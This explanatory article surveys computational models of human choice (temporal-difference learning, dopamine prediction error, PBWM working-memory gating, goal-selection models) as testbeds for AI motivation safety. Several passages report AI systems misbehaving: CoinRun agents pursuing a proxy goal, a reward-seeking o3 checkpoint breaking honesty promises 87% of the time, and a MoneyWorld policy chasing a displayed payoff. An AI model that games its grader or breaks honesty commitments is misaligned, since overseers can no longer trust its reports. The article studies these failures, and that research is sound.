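# Computational models of human decision-making as testbeds for AI motivation safety

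## What is being tested when a model of human choice is used to study AI motivation?

Computational models of human decision-making are equations or programs that reproduce how people learn what is valuable, keep a goal in mind and choose between options. Psychologists and neuroscientists built them to explain behaviour and brain recordings. The models share much of their mathematics with reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal of success.

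The shared mathematics also lets experimenters use these models to study AI motivation. An experimenter puts a model into a toy environment (a simulated world small enough to work out the right behaviour exactly) and lets it learn. The model and environment together form a testbed. Because the experimenter knows both completely, they can produce a suspected failure, measure it and analyse it. They study the model's learned motivation, meaning what it has come to pursue through learning, as opposed to the reward that trained it. The experiment tests the hypothesis that a system with a certain design, rewarded for one thing, will learn to pursue another. Whether the hypothesis also holds for a large AI system is a separate and harder question.

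### Reward, value and policy

CoinRun, a simple platform video game, illustrates the basic terms. The agent, the system that acts, starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin yields a reward of 10, and everything else yields 0. Reward is the signal that training uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state it might be in. In CoinRun, each state is a picture on the screen. Value is the agent's learned estimate of the reward still to come. A position one jump away from the coin yields no reward but has a high value, because the agent usually goes on to reach the coin. The designer sets the reward, and the agent has to learn the values and the policy from experience.

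Training an agent with reward does not copy the designer's purpose into it. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines it was using to recognise, seek and put away trash. What the trained agent pursues depends on which routines grew strong, so someone has to examine the agent to find out.

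*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, against a wall. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but during training, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, and the agents had learned to go right. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the reward itself is a poor stand-in for what the designer wants. Its example of misspecification is an experiment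 in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but were correct no more often than before.

An agent may also come to pursue the reward process itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this in language models, which are often trained with a grader, an automated process that scores their output. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that seeks the grader's approval acts the same as one that pursues the intended goal. To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of one model on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then measured how much the copies' behaviour changed. They used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. At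 a late checkpoint, the copy taught that the grader rewards finishing the task broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy taught the opposite. At an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training.

This is in tension with a stronger claim in Turner's essay, that agents of this general type will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. The conflict is less direct than it looks, because the test on o3 doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval as an end from one that seeks it for some other purpose.

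### How value grows out of error

The most widely used rule for learning values is the temporal-difference rule. It compares what the agent expected a moment ago with what it has just received plus what it now expects:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) then changes by α × error

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value of the state the agent is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the state it is entering. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The learning rate α is the fraction of the error, called the reward prediction error, that the agent adds to V(now) at each update.

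Suppose a light comes on and a thirsty animal then gets juice worth 1. The trial ends there, so V(next) is 0. Let α be 0.1 and the light's starting value be 0.

| Trial | Value of the light before | Error when the juice arrives | Value of the light after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |

Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After n trials the value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 0.9 on trial 22. Once the value is close to 1, delivering the juice produces almost no error, and omitting it produces an error of about −1.

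If a tone comes before the light and γ is 0.9, the tone gains no value on the first trial, because the light is still worthless. On the second, the light has a value of 0.1, so the error at the tone is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the tone's value becomes 0.009. After the third trial it is about 0.025. The tone gains value even though juice never directly follows it, because value spreads backwards from a reward to whatever reliably comes before it. A learner that couldn't do this would never manage a task with more than one step, but the same process can attach value to things that nobody meant the learner to pursue.

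### The dopamine reading

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague matched this error to the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain of macaque monkeys. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes their observations. The neurons fired when juice came unexpectedly. Once a visual cue reliably preceded the juice, they fired at the cue and no longer at the juice. When expected juice failed to come, their firing dropped. The arithmetic above matches each observation. It produces an error at the cue because the cue arrives without warning and raises expected reward from 0 to nearly 1.

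*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55 and 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons behaved this way. It also describes causal evidence. An animal that already knows that one cue predicts food learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside it, presumably because no error is left to drive the learning. Artificially stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to make rats learn about the second cue. But Dudhabhate and Costa also list dopamine neurons whose activity looks nothing like a prediction error, and cases in which dopamine supports learning without any reward. They expect the field to improve the theory significantly or abandon it.

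In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested how the time between rewards affects the learning rate. They gave two groups of thirsty mice the same pairing of a brief tone with sugar water. Mice that waited a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, while mice that waited ten minutes needed about 9, so total training time was about the same. In the worked example α was a free choice, but in these mice the amount learned per trial rose in proportion to the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues prefer a different model, in which each reward triggers learning about which cues came before it.

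The temporal-difference rule is a working algorithm, and programs that learned by it have played backgammon and chess at master level. Its behavior in a testbed's toy world doesn't depend on what mice do, but an argument that requires the brain to use this rule is much less secure.

### Habit and planning

After moving house, people can work out a new route home from work, but they may still take the turn towards the old address if they are chatting to a friend or listening to the radio. Drummond and Niv use this case in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* to distinguish two ways of choosing. In model-free choice, the driver relies on stored values and takes the turn that has the highest value from hundreds of earlier trips. In model-based choice, the driver predicts where each turn leads and evaluates the result, so learning the new address is enough to change the decision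 at once. This takes more time and effort, which is why people tend to stop doing it when they are distracted.

The stored value is one number with no record of the outcomes that went into it, so the single fact can't change it. It falls only when new trips go unrewarded. With α at 0.1, a value of 1 is still 0.48 after seven unrewarded trips to the old house.

Experimenters train rats to press a lever for food, make the food unattractive by pairing it with illness, and then test whether the rats still press when no food is delivered. Rats press much less after moderate training but keep pressing after long training. In a variant by Bernard Balleine and colleagues, hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When tested on a full stomach, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain far less. Drummond and Niv suggest that the brain uses whichever system, habit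 or prediction, is less uncertain, and that predictions become more uncertain with every extra step ahead. The rats' two actions give conflicting evidence about whether they still want the food, so a learning system's behavior may not reveal a single goal.

People use a mix of model-free and model-based learning. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, used a task in which each first choice usually leads to one of two second stages and occasionally to the other. When a reward follows a rare transition, a model-free learner repeats the first choice because it was rewarded, while a model-based learner switches because the other option more often leads to the stage that gave the reward. People's choices showed both influences, as did a brain signal in the striatum that the researchers had expected to be purely model-free.

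### Where this happens in the brain

Two brain regions recur throughout the literature. The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the brain's outer layer, behind the forehead. The basal ganglia are a set of structures beneath the cortex, and the striatum is their main input. *What can clinical disorders involving the basal ganglia tell us* describes five parallel loops that run from the cortex through the basal ganglia and back, serving movement, thought and motivation. O'Reilly, Russin and Herd write in *Computational models of motivated frontal function* that the frontal cortex generates and evaluates candidate plans, the basal ganglia help select one, and the cortex then keeps it active to steer behaviour. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* compares the striatum to a switchboard that selects a course of behaviour and keeps it going until some condition ends it. In this account,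 the prefrontal cortex adjusts the striatum when the situation changes. Habit and planning seem to depend on different loops. Rats with damage to the outer upper part of the striatum still react when a food loses its appeal, even after long training.

### Fitting behaviour and explaining it

"Model" can mean two different things. A model fitted to behaviour has a few free parameters, such as the learning rate or the relative weight of planning and habit, which a researcher tunes until the model's choices match those of a person or animal. A model of mechanism is a hypothesis about the parts that produce the choices, including which brain area holds the plan, which connections change with dopamine, and what goes wrong if either is removed. O'Reilly and colleagues describe a model of mechanism with separate components for outcomes, plans and the overall worth of a plan.

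A model's good fit to behavior is weak evidence about the mechanism that produced it. *The computational psychiatry of reward* points out that different algorithms can carry out the same computation, so researchers look for the signature of a particular algorithm in the brain. For example, one could probably fit the temporal-difference rule to the mice that waited a minute between rewards and get one learning rate, then fit it to the mice that waited ten minutes and get a rate about ten times as large. Both fits might look fine, but neither alone would reveal that the time between rewards sets the learning rate. This is a practical problem for work on motivation, because finding out why a learner pursues the wrong thing requires changing its parts one at a time, and the parts of a model that has only been fitted to behavior may not correspond to anything in the system it imitates.

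Models of human choice are also used in AI safety to help an AI system infer what people want. Developers often train a neural network to predict how a human would rate a candidate behaviour and then use its predictions as the reward, a method that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes. Here the model represents the human, so errors in it lead to mistakes about what people want. For example, if a driver goes to their old house out of habit, an observer who knew nothing of habit would conclude that they want to visit it. In a testbed, the model represents the AI. It can predict people rather badly and still be useful, provided that it learns in a way that produces the failure under study. This requires a model whose goals can change, however well it predicts people.

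### Possibility, cause and forecast

A testbed can be used to prove that a failure is possible, explain what causes it, or predict how another system will behave. Each use requires stronger evidence than the one before.

One clean case is enough to show that a failure is possible. The reward has to be correct (if the claim is about misgeneralization), the agent has to remain competent in the new setting, and the result has to hold across repeated training runs. The CoinRun result meets all of these conditions, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) reports a newer case from a synthetic sandbox called MoneyWorld, where reinforcement learning produced a policy that pursued a displayed payoff to the detriment of the true task, and followed the display wherever the researchers rewrote it. Neither result shows how often such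 failures happen elsewhere.

To explain a behaviour, an experimenter must change the suspected cause, hold everything else constant, and rule out other explanations. Che and Wu did part of this by including policies that never saw the display, and those policies stayed honest. Langosco and colleagues went further. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin, which suggests that its fixed position had caused the original failure. In the replication, spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere. These results did not show what the original agents had learned, since "run right" and "run to the tall wall" both fit their behaviour. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured running right. They also found that the part of the agent that chose actions and the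 part that estimated values had learned different proxies for the coin, so even in this small game the agent did not have a single goal.

Forecasting from one system to another requires grounds for thinking that the same cause operates in both, and ideally a prediction recorded in advance that comes true. The CoinRun results make it reasonable to expect other learners to pursue whatever coincides with reward in training, and the o3 results fit that expectation. But the evidence about o3 came from tests on o3, and the remedy that worked in CoinRun may not transfer. Varied levels helped in the game because the coin was no longer always at the right-hand end. Højmark and colleagues argue, but did not test, that varied training may leave reward-seeking unchanged, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well in the new situations too. If they are right, a forecast based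 on CoinRun would have predicted the failure roughly correctly but been wrong about how to fix it.

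## How does the prefrontal-basal ganglia model learn what to keep in mind?

Working memory is the small store that holds goals and other information in mind while a person acts on them. Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank's *Making working memory work* (2006) presents a well-developed model of its mechanism, called the prefrontal cortex basal ganglia working memory model (PBWM). Many earlier models did not explain how the brain controls what it holds, as if a little person inside the head already knew what mattered. In PBWM, the brain learns this control by trial and error, with dopamine as the training signal.

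Working memory has to protect its contents from distraction, but it also has to take in new information as soon as the situation changes. PBWM switches between these conflicting demands by gating, the learned decision whether to let new information in or keep what is there.

### Slots and gates

The model's prefrontal cortex consists of separate groups of neurons called stripes, each of which works as a memory slot. When a symbol appears on a screen, the upper layers of every stripe briefly register it. Go and NoGo units in the striatum, one set for each stripe, compete over whether to store it. If the Go units are sufficiently more active, they lift the basal ganglia's usual inhibition of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. The thalamus then excites the stripe, opening a gate that lets the symbol into the stripe's deep layers, where it replaces whatever they held. After the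 gate closes, the deep neurons keep the symbol active by exciting one another, and later symbols don't disturb it until the gate opens again.

If NoGo wins, the deep layers keep what they had, so in this model a NoGo signal protects a memory. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, describe that as unsettled, because in other models NoGo activity suppresses the cortex directly. They add that nobody has done the experiments to show whether the brain's gates line up with its anatomical stripes. They also suggest that the basal ganglia may mainly control what leaves working memory, while a separate route through the thalamus controls what enters.

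PBWM's idea of a learned gate came partly from an AI model, the long short-term memory network of 1997. That network has a gate for nearly every memory unit and learns by an algorithm that brains could hardly run. PBWM has coarser gates and is a less powerful learner.

Dopamine trains the gates. When an outcome is better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the Go connections that drove recent gating and weakens the NoGo connections. When an outcome is worse than expected, a dip in dopamine does the reverse. At first the gates open and shut more or less at random, and whatever gating happens to come before reward becomes more likely.

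Later versions distinguish input gates, which control what enters a stripe, from output gates, which control whether a held item reaches the areas that select a response. A driver can therefore hold the second turn of a route in mind while acting on the first. In simulations by Kriete and Noelle (2011), the model also seemed to need output gating to handle new combinations of familiar pieces.

Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, looked for the two gates in people. Participants held one letter and one symbol in mind and compared each new item with the stored one of the same kind. If the frame was red, they also stored the new item, and if it was blue, they left memory alone. They responded more slowly when they had to switch between storing an item and leaving memory alone, or between letters and symbols. When they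 had to make both switches at once, the delay was shorter than the two separate delays combined, so the operations probably overlap. Brain wave recordings also showed a separate signal for each. These results are decent evidence for two operations but weaker evidence about the basal ganglia, since slower responses also fit an older account in which attention has to move from one held item to another.

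### A short sequence in the 1-2-AX task

In the 1-2-AX task, numbers and letters appear one at a time, and the network has to give one response to targets and another to everything else. If the latest number was a 1, the target is an X that comes right after an A. If it was a 2, the target is a Y that comes right after a B. The latest number sets the rule however long ago it appeared, so the network needs one memory slot for the rule and another for the previous letter.

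The table follows a network that has learned to put numbers in slot 1 and the first letter of each pair in slot 2. The slots start without these roles. The slot columns show what each slot holds after the symbol, and the last column shows what would happen if the network made one wrong decision at that step and got everything else right.

| Step | Symbol | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Target? | A wrong gating decision and its result |
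|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | empty | no | Slot 1 stays shut. The network has no rule and guesses at step 3. |
| 2 | A | 1 | A | no | Slot 2 stays shut. The network misses the target at step 3. |
| 3 | X | 1 | A | yes | After the response, X enters slot 1 and replaces the 1. No error follows. |
| 4 | B | 1 | B | no | Slot 2 stays shut and keeps A. The network takes the X at step 5 for a target. |
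| 5 | X | 1 | B | no | X enters slot 2. No error follows, because B replaces it at step 7. |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | B | no | Slot 1 stays shut and keeps the 1. The network misses the target at step 8. |
| 7 | B | 2 | B | no | B enters slot 1 and replaces the 2. The network guesses at step 8. |
| 8 | Y | 2 | B | yes | The output gate of slot 1 stays shut. The network holds the right rule but guesses. |

The mistake at step 3 erases the rule from memory, but the network would still receive full reward for the sequence, because B followed by X is a non-target under both rules and the 2 then refills the slot. Dopamine would then make the mistake more likely next time. The mistake would reduce the reward only if a pair whose answer depends on the rule, such as another A and X or a B and Y, came before the 2.

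### How credit reaches an old decision

Storing the 1 brings no reward in itself. The reward comes two steps later, and in a longer sequence the gap could be dozens of symbols. If the dopamine burst at step 3 changed only the connections active at that moment, it would reinforce the handling of the X, and the network would never learn to store the 1.

The temporal-difference rule deals with such gaps by passing value backwards one step at a time, for example from the juice to the light and then to the tone. This works well when the steps reliably follow each other. In a working memory task, however, the distractors change from trial to trial, and one unreliable step weakens the value passed to all the steps before it. PBWM therefore used a different critic, the component that compares outcomes with expectations and produces the dopamine signal. *PVLV*, by O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues, divides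 the critic's job between two systems, primary value and learned value.

The primary value system learns to expect reward at the moment it arrives. Its error is r − r̂, the reward received minus the reward expected, with no term for reward still to come. The learned value system attaches value to cues:

change in a cue's value = ε × (r − the cue's value), but only when reward is present or expected

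Here ε is the learning rate. The cue's value does not change at any other time. If it did, a cue that came well before the reward would lose value each time it appeared, because no reward is present then.

A cue can gain value in this way only if it is present, in the world or in working memory, when the reward comes. Suppose the gate happens to open for a 1, and the 1 is still in its slot when the network gets a target right. The learned value system then links the held 1 with reward. The next time a 1 enters the slot, the held pattern itself sets off a dopamine burst, which strengthens the Go connections that just let the 1 in. The number of distractors between the 1 and the reward makes no difference. O'Reilly and colleagues give the example of a dog that gets excited when its leash jingles, although its owner may still turn off the television and check e-mail before the walk.

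The learned value system also has a slower half that learns the same values and subtracts them from the burst. Without it, a cue once linked with reward would keep producing bursts after its value had fallen, and the network would massively overlearn whatever actions came with it. When a cue loses value, the fast half's estimate drops first, and subtracting the slow half's older, higher estimate produces a dip.

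The temporal-difference rule lets value spread back from a reward along a chain of cues of any length, while PVLV predicts that almost none spreads past the second link. O'Reilly and colleagues found only two references on longer chains in animals, and both reported weak learning or none. The choice of critic could therefore determine how readily a simulated agent comes to value things that lead to reward but are not rewarding themselves.

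Later versions of PBWM use synaptic tags, rather than cue-driven dopamine, to assign credit to gating actions. LibreTexts' *The PBWM Computational Model*, a textbook chapter by the model's builders, calls the older scheme much more complex and error-prone than the new one. Each gating action tags the connections that took part in it, and the tags last until the next dopamine signal, which changes all the tagged connections together. Tags like these exist in real synapses and can persist for up to 90 minutes.

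Tagging is simple but indiscriminate. If opening one stripe is useful and another stripe reliably opens at the same time by coincidence, the burst strengthens both. The chapter calls this "superstitious" gating, and it shows on a small scale how reward can produce learned behaviour that does nothing to earn that reward.

The network may also need to remember its own actions. *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2013) describes a PBWM agent that moves through a set of rooms, choosing left or right at each step, and finds reward only in the last rooms. The agent has to keep a short history of its choices so that the dopamine burst or dip at the end can strengthen or weaken them.

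### When there is more to remember than fits

Most PBWM studies used symbols, which a network either remembers or doesn't, and never gave it more items than it had slots. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2025) dropped both restrictions. Its network saw two, three or four coloured bars in turn, each at a different angle. It then saw one of the angles without its colour and had to reproduce the colour. The reward shrank as the error grew, and was negative if the answer was too far off. Reward trained the gates, while correction with the right colour trained the connections that turn a held pattern into a response. Each network had 50,000 training trials, and the results are averages over at least 80 networks with different random starting connections.

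In the main comparison, every network had two stripes. In the control networks, both stripes stored colours exactly as they came. In the chunking networks, one stripe did this and the other took its input from a blending layer. If a new colour was close to one already in memory, this layer produced a colour in between. Two greens could then share a stripe, less precisely, and leave the other stripe free for a red. The blending threshold was fixed, but the network had to learn when to store the blend and when to store the original.

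With two bars, both kinds of network did about equally well, though the chunking networks were slightly less precise. With three or four bars, all the networks had to guess some of the time, but the chunking networks guessed less and were more often exactly right. This advantage appeared when the colours the network didn't have to recall were similar to one another and vanished when they were far apart, as would be expected if blending those colours had made room for the one it did have to recall. Training also led the gates to favour the exact stripe slightly with two bars, and the blended stripe increasingly with three and four.

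The control networks failed in a way that matters more for motivation. They used both stripes on every trial with two bars, but with three or four they used their stripes less and sometimes left one empty, even though there was more to store. Some errors were unavoidable, because the networks could be tested on a bar they had no room to store. Each error produced a dopamine dip that discouraged all the recent gating, including gating that would have earned reward if another bar had been tested. After enough dips, NoGo outweighed Go and the gate stayed shut. Soni and Frank call this "giving up". The reward scheme always favoured remembering, so the fault lay in how the learning rule assigned blame for errors.

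Adding stripes didn't solve the problem. With four bars and four stripes, the chunking networks still did better than the controls. Control networks with eight stripes guessed slightly less than two-stripe chunking networks but didn't give exact answers any more often. They read out an average of 2.53 stripes at once, compared with 1.08 for two-stripe networks, so their answer was a mixture.

Soni and Frank attribute this to credit assignment, since a network with more stripes has more gating decisions that might have led to the reward. As support, they give the probability that a network gating at random gets an item right. With n stripes and N bars, this is (n − 1)^(N−1) / n^N, because later bars must not overwrite the item's stripe and the network must then read the right stripe. They write that this probability falls as stripes increase, but for four bars it is about 6% with two stripes,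 11% with four and 8% with eight. Random search works best when there are as many stripes as bars. The mixed read-outs are better evidence for their explanation than the formula is.

The researchers also changed the strength of the dopamine bursts and dips. With two bars, networks did best when bursts and dips were about equally strong. With three or four, where rewards were rarer, they did best when bursts were somewhat stronger. When dips were sufficiently stronger than bursts, even the chunking networks stopped using both stripes reliably. Soni and Frank suggest that something similar may contribute to memory problems in Parkinson's disease, ADHD and schizophrenia. This is a hypothesis, since they ran only simulations and tested no patients. Their networks also learned the task from scratch, while people hear the instructions and need little or no practice.

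### One maze, two solutions

Even when gating succeeds, the reward may not determine what a network holds in memory. In *Learning to use working memory*, Lloyd, Becker and colleagues (2012) trained six rats in a maze that first made them turn left or right, then led them along a central arm to a junction, where they got a reward for turning in the same direction again. The rats ran about 36 trials a session and took between 17 and 25 sessions to reach at least 85% correct in three sessions. The researchers then reversed the rule to reward the opposite turn, and every rat learned the new rule faster than the first.

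The computer models in this study are simpler than PBWM, with a single memory slot. At each step, a gating part either stores what the agent currently observes or keeps the old content. At the junction, a motor part uses the slot's content to pick a direction. The researchers tried two standard learning algorithms. The actor-critic learns the values of situations and, separately, preferences for actions, which is also the basic arrangement in PBWM. SARSA learns a value for each action in each situation. The researchers tuned both models to the number of sessions the rats had needed to learn the first rule, and both fitted reasonably well.

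They then ran each tuned model 100 times. Some runs ended with a "remember both" policy, in which the slot held the first turn whether it was left or right. Others ended with "remember one", in which the agent might, for example, store only right turns. After a left turn, its slot held the sight of the central arm instead, and the motor part had learned to go left whenever the slot held that sight. About 70% of SARSA runs and 80% of actor-critic runs ended with "remember one", partly because there are two ways to remember one turn and only one way to remember both.

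The two policies earn the same reward, so an experimenter has to look into the slot or change the maze to tell them apart. If the agent started halfway along the central arm, without a first turn, a "remember one" agent that stores right turns would go left as if it had just turned left, while a "remember both" agent would have little basis for choosing. Lloyd and colleagues didn't run this test, and the prediction is an inference from the policies they found. The rats' behaviour also doesn't show which policy they used.

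The learning rules did differ after the reversal. SARSA mostly kept its memory policy and relearned only which way to turn, so it learned faster the second time, as the rats did. The actor-critic fell well below chance and took about as long to learn as it had the first time. Its preferences had no upper limit, so they had grown large and took a long time to reverse. When the researchers limited them to between 0 and 1, the actor-critic also learned faster the second time. If an agent keeps pursuing something that is no longer rewarded, this may therefore be a side effect of how its learning rule stores preferences.

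### From memory to motivation

Frank and Claus, in *Anatomy of a Decision*, simulated how the contents of working memory influence choice. The basal ganglia in their model slowly learn how often each option is rewarded. The orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes, holds the size of recent gains and losses in working memory and uses it to bias the basal ganglia. The full model estimated the value of its options better than the basal ganglia alone, and it switched faster when the rewards changed. Damaging the orbitofrontal part made the model worse at reversing a learned choice and at adjusting when a reward lost its appeal, as similar damage does in patients and animals. The information in working memory thus affected what the model went on pursuing, although the modellers had removed that information themselves rather than a learned gate shutting it out.

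A learned gate could plausibly do the same. Suppose a network trains on 1-2-AX sequences in which a 2 almost never appears. Keeping the 1 is then nearly always right, and letting other symbols into its slot causes errors, so dopamine builds up NoGo connections that protect it. If 2s later become common, the network will continue to look competently for an A and an X after the rule has changed. It can recover only if it sometimes lets a 2 into the slot, because a reward can strengthen only an opening that happened. If it never does, its errors cause dopamine dips, which may strengthen NoGo further.

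None of these studies simulated that whole case. Soni and Frank simulated the second half, in which punishment shuts gates that should open, but their networks ended up with empty slots rather than an outdated rule. The first half, in which an old cue stays active because holding it used to bring reward, is an inference from the learning rule. PVLV might offer some protection, since a held 1 that no longer precedes reward would lose value and start to produce dopamine dips. The dips would weaken the tendency to store a 1, but they wouldn't by themselves open the gate to a 2.

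If the inference is right, an agent with accurate values for both rules could still wrongly act on the old one because the new one never gets into memory. Changing the reward would do little until something made the gate open. The same problem could arise with goals, since some models of how the brain selects a goal use the same circuits, and perhaps in language models, where researchers have found operations that resemble gating.

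## How do brain models choose a goal and stick to it?

The circuits that let information into working memory can also determine whether the brain adopts a plan. Randall O'Reilly's group has built two models on this idea. The Proposer-Predictor-Actor-Critic model simulates the choice of plan. The Rubicon model adds goal engagement, the state after that choice in which an agent organises its behaviour around completing the goal.

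### One plan at a time

*Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with four parts. The Proposer, in the cortex, takes in the current situation and goal and settles on one candidate plan. The Predictor, also in the cortex, predicts where the plan will lead, what that result offers, and how much reward it would bring given the goal. The Actor, in the basal ganglia, uses the predicted reward to accept or reject the plan through competition between Go and NoGo units. If it rejects the plan, the units representing it become less active, another plan replaces it, and the cycle repeats for up to five plans. After the agent carries out an accepted plan, the Critic's dopamine signal trains the Proposer and the Actor, while the Predictor learns from what happened.

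The simulated task is abstract but can be pictured as foraging. From each of ten places, the model can take one of five routes. Each route leads to one of ten other places, which offers one of four outcomes, such as food or water. The model gets a reward if the outcome matches its current goal. A failed plan brings no punishment, so the model can detect failure only by comparing the missing reward with an expectation. Without the Critic's expectations, it learned only from success and came to accept every plan. In each of 50 runs, the researchers kept four of the 40 pairings of place and goal out of training to test the model on later.

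Most models of the basal ganglia weigh all the options at once. Herd and colleagues think this is right for well-practised choices, but that in new and complex ones people consider the options one at a time. They cite recordings from monkeys choosing between two pictures, in which neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex represented the value of one option and then the other, rarely both at once. Their model's activity shows the same pattern, but they built it to work that way, so the match is better evidence for one-at-a-time choice than for the rest of the design.

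### How practice turns prediction into habit

The table gives the share of trials in which each version of the model chose a plan that met its goal. Random choice would succeed about 32% of the time.

| Version | Trained pairings | New pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 95.9% | 47.7% |
| No Proposer, plans drawn at random | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| Predictor estimates only the reward | 92.9% | 25.9% |
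| Predictor doesn't separate its steps | 89.0% | 20.6% |
| No Predictor | 69.9% | 21.1% |

The full model should have done better on new pairings. If it has learned while thirsty that a route leads to an orchard, it only has to combine this with what orchards offer when it is hungry. The version without a Proposer did this well, so the problem came from what the Proposer had learned. By the end of training, the Proposer's first suggestion was right 74.2% of the time, and the Actor had become biased towards accepting it. With new pairings, the first suggestion was right only 22.4% of the time, but the Actor still accepted many of the wrong suggestions. It must have rejected some, because otherwise the model's accuracy would also have been about 22%.

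Herd and colleagues propose that habits form as the cortex gets better at suggesting a good enough plan straight away, which makes the check on that plan matter less. The model also gets faster because it considers fewer plans before choosing. The Predictor still runs every time, so the model's habit consists of the Actor relying less on its predictions. O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum*, suggest that the brain also decides whether to predict at all, so a person who is in a hurry or has little at stake can approve the first plan without predicting its outcome. They had not yet simulated that decision.

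The Proposer's output depends on the current goal, so these habits are ways of pursuing particular goals. This also makes them different from the habits of a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer likes.

Forgetting may also explain part of the drop on new pairings. The Predictor learns only from plans that the Actor accepts, and Herd and colleagues found that it partly forgets what it learned about unrewarding plans once the model stops choosing them. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by checking the predicted reward just before the Actor accepts a bad plan. A high prediction would mean the model was wrong about the world, while a low one would mean it correctly predicted failure and went ahead anyway, which would be much more interesting as a fault of motivation.

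The bottom three versions in the table had extra help. The first got preliminary training on randomly chosen plans, the second had larger cortical layers, and the third received punishments for failure and had a stricter threshold for accepting plans. None did better than chance on new pairings. The model therefore seems able to reuse its knowledge because it predicts places and outcomes in separate steps, although the researchers built those steps in.

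Two further experiments changed how much risk the model took. In both, three of the four outcomes brought a reward, and the fourth, when it occurred, brought a punishment of 1 a quarter of the time. In the first experiment, with rewards of 0.2, strengthening the NoGo side of the Actor made the model accept fewer bad plans. In the second, with rewards of 0.5, the researchers trained the Predictor on mostly good or mostly bad outcomes, as if it had heard about other people's experiences, and trained the Actor on a balanced mix. The model chose a bad plan 46.6% of the time when its Predictor was trained on mostly good outcomes, compared with 7.9% when it was trained on mostly bad ones. An agent can therefore look reckless because its threshold for accepting plans is low or because its forecasts are optimistic, and an experimenter who sees only its choices might wrongly conclude that it likes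 risk.

### Two value functions

The task above ends as soon as the model has chosen, but most goals take longer to reach. The Rubicon model describes what happens between choosing a goal and reaching it. It is named after the river Julius Caesar crossed when he committed himself to civil war. The psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer proposed the original theory in 1987, and O'Reilly's group developed its version independently.

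*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) argues that the brain values things differently before and after it commits to a goal. While selecting a goal, it carefully weighs the benefits and drawbacks of the options. Once it has committed, progress towards the goal produces dopamine, and the original weighing largely stops affecting behaviour. For example, someone may take a long time to choose a film and then watch it to the end even though it is bad. The brain still learns how good the outcome was and how much effort it took, but uses this only when it next chooses a goal.

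One reason to commit to a goal is that it makes failure more informative. *Rubicon*, the Computational Cognitive Neuroscience group's online account of the theory, points out that an agent that fails after a half-hearted attempt can't tell whether its plan was bad or it didn't try hard enough. But commitment is also risky, so the agent has to be choosy about its goals. This would explain why people put off a tax return and then, once they start, find that it isn't so bad.

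The theory that people use two value functions rests on limited evidence. The 2014 paper starts from observations of daily life that it describes as anecdotal. O'Reilly, in *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, also mentions experiments in which people preferred to do the harder task first, and attributes this to a wish to be rid of the dread. He may be right, but if the theory can explain both putting tasks off and doing them early, it is hard to test with either behavior.

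### From exploring to giving up

The cycle starts with exploration. A hungry simulated rat has no active goal and looks around until it sees a cue that it has learned to associate with food. It then evaluates the opportunity, with several areas of the frontal cortex each contributing one part of the assessment:

| Area | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | The particular benefit on offer, such as food or water |
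| Infralimbic cortex | How good that benefit is, as a general value |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | The cost of getting it, such as effort and time |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | The plan of action |
| Prelimbic cortex | The overall utility, which sets benefit against cost |

These areas influence one another until they settle on an outcome and a plan that fit together. Their assigned roles are not final, since O'Reilly's 2020 article assigned overall utility to the anterior cingulate.

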